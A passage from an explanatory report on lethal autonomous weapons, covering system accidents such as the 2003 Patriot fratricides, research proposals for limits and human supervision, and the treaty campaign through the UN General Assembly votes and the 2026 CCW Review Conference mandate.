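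The danger is greater when an army has many copies of the same machine, because they all share the same flaws. A software error, or an enemy who has found a way to trick the machines, could make the whole force fail at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

Scharre argued that better testing would reduce the risk but could not remove it, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure quickly sets off the next, and operators have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow's main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A leaking seal led to the shutdown of two cooling pumps, a valve that someone had left closed blocked the backup supply, and a repair tag hid the light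 that would have shown the valve was closed. Another valve then stuck open. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

Each of those faults was minor, and engineers could have prevented any of them had they known where to look, but there are too many possible combinations to test them all. Eight American F-22 fighters once lost their computer systems when they crossed the international date line, which no test had covered. Scharre also cited a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code for the most rigorously checked software. At the lower rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would still contain about 2,000 errors.

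The military evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, which had often performed badly in exercises, failed to correct the mistake. The operator, who had to approve the shot, did so, and the Tornado's crew died. Army researchers blamed "automation bias", an uncritical trust in the machine.

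The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. To prepare, the operator brought the system to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it had turned towards that aircraft.

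These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18 percent. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, the chance of an error in any one encounter was tiny. Scharre argued that very unlikely failures become almost certain given enough encounters.

The Patriot cases are good evidence that complex weapons have accidents. They are weaker evidence that a human operator is a safeguard, since a person approved the first shot and unwittingly set off the second. Boulanin and Verbruggen pointed to a similar case from 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly registered a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, but the crew believed that an attacker was diving at them. Scharre could answer with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning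 of five American missiles to be false. These accidents also don't refute his study's narrower claim that an operator who fails to prevent the first error can often stop the weapon from repeating it. Scharre argued from the design of such weapons that a whole fleet could fail, but he had no actual case of this.

Scharre's study recommended combining people and machines wherever possible and weighing the remaining risk against military need. It did not conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons. CNAS (2017) returned to the Patriot a year later in a study by John Hawley, an army researcher whose work Scharre had used. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the navy, judged that the problems critics commonly raise pose a low risk to civilians and friendly forces. It argued that critics overlook the larger military process around each weapon.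 That process did not prevent the two Patriot accidents in 2003, although two accidents in a whole campaign also fit CNA's view that such events are rare.

### From describing weapons to limiting them

UNIDIR studied a wider range of questions. According to its *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, it began its project in 2013 because many states were still trying to understand the issues before choosing between a ban, a moratorium, national rules and waiting. It preferred "technologies" to "robots" so that the series could cover software and whole networks of machines. One paper argued that ethics and social values lie close to the core of the debate, and another, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations*, looked beyond physical weapons. In 2018 UNIDIR published a primer on artificial intelligence for readers with no technical training.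 UNIDIR (2021) counted 15 in-depth studies since 2013. By then it had also run exercises in which 198 experts from 75 countries discussed autonomy at different steps of targeting.

One of its recurring points was that autonomy comes in degrees and differs from intelligence. Autonomy is the freedom a system has in pursuing a goal, and intelligence is its ability to find the best way to reach that goal. A landmine has a lot of autonomy but no intelligence, which is one reason why waiting for more intelligent machines could mean overlooking the problem.

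The most practical proposal came from SIPRI and the ICRC together. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, started from the fact that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. They wanted users to have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack and to be able to limit them as the law requires. They proposed three types of control, to be combined according to the situation:

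- **Limits on the weapon:** what it may attack, for how long and over what area, with a way to deactivate it.
- **Limits on the surroundings:** using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- **Human supervision:** letting a person watch the weapon and intervene where necessary.

The scheme can be applied to very different weapons. A tank's protection system reacts too fast for a person to supervise, so its safety has to come from strictly limiting its targets and keeping people away. The scheme does not specify how much of each control is enough, and the report left states to choose between binding rules, standards and best practice. The report suggested that weapons that target people might need stricter limits for ethical reasons.

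Campaigners made their own surveys. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the Campaign, reviewed weapons with growing autonomy in *Where to Draw the Line* (2017) and used the review to argue for new law. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) began with possible elements of a treaty, then covered artificial intelligence, target recognition and swarms. It included examples of artificial intelligence in weapons, a subject on which SIPRI's 2017 findings had quickly become dated.

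Also in 2023, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. They were concerned about how much control operators really have over particular strikes, and about the weapons' use against people and in towns. The catalogue was not limited to weapons known to attack unaided, so its total does not show growth from SIPRI's four.

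UNIDIR's recent work has moved towards military uses of artificial intelligence in general. UNIDIR (2023) listed a study of 18 military tasks outside the use of force. The institute held its first global conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva in March 2025. In February 2026 it published reflections on regional consultations that Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands had organised with France, Kenya and Pakistan. This newer work updates the context of the older studies more than their data on weapons.

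### What delegations did with the research

The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded both the 2020 report and the mapping study. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who chaired the GGE in 2019, took part in the workshop behind the 2020 report, as did Peter Asaro of ICRAC and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Some research also became part of the official record. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study of the technical side of human control, went to the GGE as a numbered working paper.

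This evidence shows that the research reached delegates, but not that it changed their positions. The institutes' own accounts don't establish influence either. UNIDIR (2021) matched its research to the GGE's agenda and showed that it had worked on the topics states were discussing, but either side could have taken the topics from the other. Sometimes the researchers clearly followed the diplomats. In 2019 the GGE called for more work on the "type and degree" of human–machine interaction, and SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) used those words in its subtitle.

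The evidence of influence is strongest for the three types of control. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at UNIDIR, described them as "now widely considered to impose practical limits" on autonomous weapons. Puscas works for a fellow institute, so this is informed opinion more than proof. But the limits on use in the GGE's summer 2026 draft closely match the 2020 report's limits on the weapon itself. States did not take SIPRI's advice to stop treating LAWS as a category. They kept the name and kept trying to describe what it covers.

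The evidence on existing weapons helped both sides. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch had already presented Phalanx and South Korean sentry guns as forerunners of killer robots, and campaigners could cite SIPRI's figures to warn that machines able to choose targets already existed. A government opposed to new law could use the same figures to argue that dozens of countries had operated such weapons for decades, under human supervision and existing rules. Boulanin and Verbruggen expected most states and campaigners to find most of the listed systems unproblematic. They wanted delegates to explain why, and to work out when a longer flight or a more crowded area would change that judgement.

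Lawyers had already reached opposite conclusions about the sentry guns. Some thought that a gun unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers could never lawfully fire by itself, while others thought it could in a place where nobody expects civilians, such as the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. More data on the guns would not resolve the disagreement, because both sides agree on what the sensors can detect.

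## How far did the campaign for a treaty get, in Geneva and at the UN General Assembly?

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch urged states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. No one counted the weapons such a ban might cover until years later. By 2026, campaigners had changed what they were asking for and most governments said they wanted some kind of treaty, but the governments that objected could still block one in Geneva.

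### The case for a ban

The campaign's case began with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge people's intentions from their behaviour. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier would probably understand the scene, but a machine might register two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

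Proportionality looked even harder to automate. The rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the value of destroying a tank can change within the hour. Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable commander would have decided, and Human Rights Watch doubted that programmers could write such judgments down in advance.

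If a machine killed unlawfully, a court might have nobody to punish. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, examined who could be held responsible. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to stop them, but this test is difficult to apply to a machine whose behaviour nobody foresaw. Programmers and manufacturers would rarely have intended the crime, and American law shields the armed forces and their contractors from most civil suits. Human Rights Watch also argued that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity because it treats the victim as an object.

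Better technology could answer much of this. Ronald Arkin, who debated Noel Sharkey at the 2014 meeting, pointed out that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge, none of which a robot feels. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the situation is clear. The United States made a related argument to the GGE in 2018, saying that smarter weapons could reduce civilian casualties. On this view, robots should be compared with how people actually behave in war. A ban that depended on machines being bad at recognising civilians would lose its justification if they became good at it. The accountability argument holds up somewhat better, because improved software would make unlawful killings rarer but would not settle whom to prosecute when one occurred.

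Supporters of the argument from dignity think it would be wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it never hit a civilian, because no person would have considered the victim and made the decision. Sceptics reply that an artillery shell doesn't consider anyone either, and that if machines did kill fewer civilians, more civilians would die without them. Supporters can answer the first point, since people chose the shell's target. They have no easy answer to the second, beyond saying that some ways of killing are wrong however many civilians are spared. Their argument is strongest against weapons that independently search for people, and gives little reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

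### From one ban to two tiers

A treaty built on that reasoning would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The Campaign moved towards it in late 2019 with a paper on the elements of a treaty, which proposed a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, and positive obligations covering every other system that selects and engages targets. By January 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) was asking for a treaty to "ban and regulate" the weapons.

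The ICRC set out the best-known version of this approach in May 2021, when it first recommended new binding rules. It wanted states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those with effects that users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it proposed the three types of restriction described in its 2020 report with SIPRI, covering the weapon, its surroundings and human supervision. Armies would be allowed to use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

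Under the ICRC's proposed rules, a sentry gun could not fire at people by itself, even in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. A Harpy could still search for and attack military radars, but probably not for nine hours over a populated district. Most missile defences would remain lawful, which made the ICRC's position easier for armies to accept than a ban on every weapon that selects and attacks its own targets.

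Governments used the two-tier structure but proposed different prohibitions. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. A year later the United States and six partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, submitted draft articles that also combined prohibitions with other measures. But their prohibitions restated existing law, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. The sentry gun would be legal under that draft wherever it could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or had only lawful ones in range. A government can therefore support "two tiers" without accepting any new prohibition.

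### Why autonomy was hard to stigmatise

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, thought the Campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. Sauer belongs to ICRAC, one of the Campaign's co-founders, so the criticism came partly from inside. Their 2020 study, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the Campaign with the efforts that won bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and antipersonnel mines in 1997. It examined how the advocates in each case described the weapon, whom they mobilised and lobbied, and which forum they chose.

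The ban on blinding lasers needed little public campaigning, and the harm was easy to grasp because everyone could imagine going blind. From 1989 to 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of specialists on the technology, the law, the injuries and their psychological effects. It tried to persuade governments rather than shame them. The United States opposed the ban at first but became a leading supporter, and states adopted it within the CCW despite the consensus rule.

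Mines were harder to ban, because armies already used them and considered them indispensable. Campaigners changed the argument with data from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs. When the CCW agreed only to weak limits, Canada led talks outside the UN, where a two-thirds majority could decide. The talks took 14 months, and China, India and Russia stayed away.

The campaign against autonomous weapons had comparable organisations behind it, and Rosert and Sauer had few complaints about its lobbying or its expertise. The campaign was difficult because of the weapons themselves. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a crew can switch it on and off, so there is no clear category to ban. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic injury and do not necessarily break the law of war, and in 2020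 there were no photographs of victims or figures showing a global crisis. The name "killer robots" attracted attention, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, and opponents could call the talks premature.

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue mainly from dignity, an argument that technical progress cannot undermine. They also advised them to ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. Finally, they recommended challenging the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, because the convention does not strictly require it and states could in theory vote. They thought it was too early to leave the CCW, since only 30 states backed a ban and no influential government was leading them.

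The diagnosis is persuasive, but both earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison can't show whether failed campaigns had used the same methods. Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that they could not rank the factors by importance.

The Campaign followed the study's advice most clearly on human control, though it had started to do so in its own 2019 paper, before the study appeared. It also put more emphasis on dignity. Its materials now prominently feature "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data, but it kept its legal arguments. It did not follow the third piece of advice. NGOs complained about the consensus rule in Geneva, but they put their effort into the UN General Assembly, which already made decisions by vote.

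### The turn to the General Assembly

The Review Conference of December 2021 had failed to open treaty negotiations, and there was no sign that the next CCW meeting would do better. No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which also includes more than 60 countries that have never joined the CCW. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee, where all members can vote, and then to the full Assembly. Austria, which took on much of the leading role that Rosert and Sauer had found vacant, put forward the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

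The First Committee has since voted on a text each autumn:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to future negotiations |
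| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument |

The full Assembly adopted the first text on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 26 other members as not voting, so the drop from 164 votes in favour in committee may be due more to absences than to lost support. According to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, the resolution also asked the Secretary-General to invite views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. This gave NGOs, which could not vote in Geneva or New York, a place in an official UN report.

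The Assembly passed the second resolution on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations*). Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that many of the states that opposed it or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. Security concerns may better explain some of the abstentions. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained, though none had abstained in committee a year earlier. Russia was at war with Ukraine and had become the main threat in the defence plans of the others. All but Romania announced in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which campaigners often present as their model.

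The consultations set up by this resolution took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. They included all UN members for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* had stressed when the committee approved them. Delegates had no mandate to negotiate, but they discussed ethics, human rights and the risk that armed groups would acquire the weapons, as well as legal questions already raised in Geneva.

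The text of October 2026 went furthest, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained on the texts of 2023 and 2024, but it voted against those of 2025 and 2026. Between 2023 and 2026 the texts moved from requesting opinions to calling for negotiations, while the number of states in favour hardly changed.

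Such resolutions are recommendations and do not bind the states that vote for them. The Assembly cannot order the CCW to negotiate or suspend its consensus rule. It could start treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but that treaty binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. None of the four resolutions on autonomous weapons started such talks, and the last one sent the matter back to Geneva.

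### The Review Conferences of 2021 and 2026

Many states wanted the 2021 conference to give a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were among those opposed, and the conference could agree only that the GGE should "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 states asked the GGE for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument.

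Support looked much broader by the next Review Conference, in November 2026, although the figures measure different things. The 30 states counted in 2020 were on the Campaign's own list of governments that wanted a ban. In September 2026 the Campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that 70 of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but that some had not explicitly asked for a binding instrument. Automated Decision Research also counted 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since its monitoring began. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters midway through the Review Conference.

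Support did grow, but part of the rise from 30 to 76 and then 98 reflects an easier question, since a government can favour a binding instrument without wanting a ban. Support was also lower among the states that spoke most. Of the 26 countries that made at least five statements at the GGE's March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research found 13 in favour of a legal instrument, eight that did not support one and five undeclared.

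Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations and producing a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, offered a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Stop Killer Robots pressed for the one-year deadline. It said states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome open.

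A clear majority backed the two-year plan early in the week, according to Løvold, and a dozen states wanted the shorter one. By Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, which meant delegates had not agreed on them. On Friday the text on the screen proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework treaty. The majority then gave way step by step. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then that phrase was removed. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

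Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, and the meeting was closed. But the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed the main point to reporters. He said some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He also expected the work to establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states may regulate, which is the two-tier idea that the mandate no longer mentions.

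The change of verb probably matters less than the other deletions. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. Unlike that mandate, which named a convention as the goal, the CCW's new one leaves the text's legal status open. The expert group is to work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Any protocol would then need consensus again.

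Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is some progress from the "possible measures" of 2021, since it refers to an instrument and attaches a date. It is also the kind of open-ended mandate that Stop Killer Robots had told states to refuse. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News). Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW.
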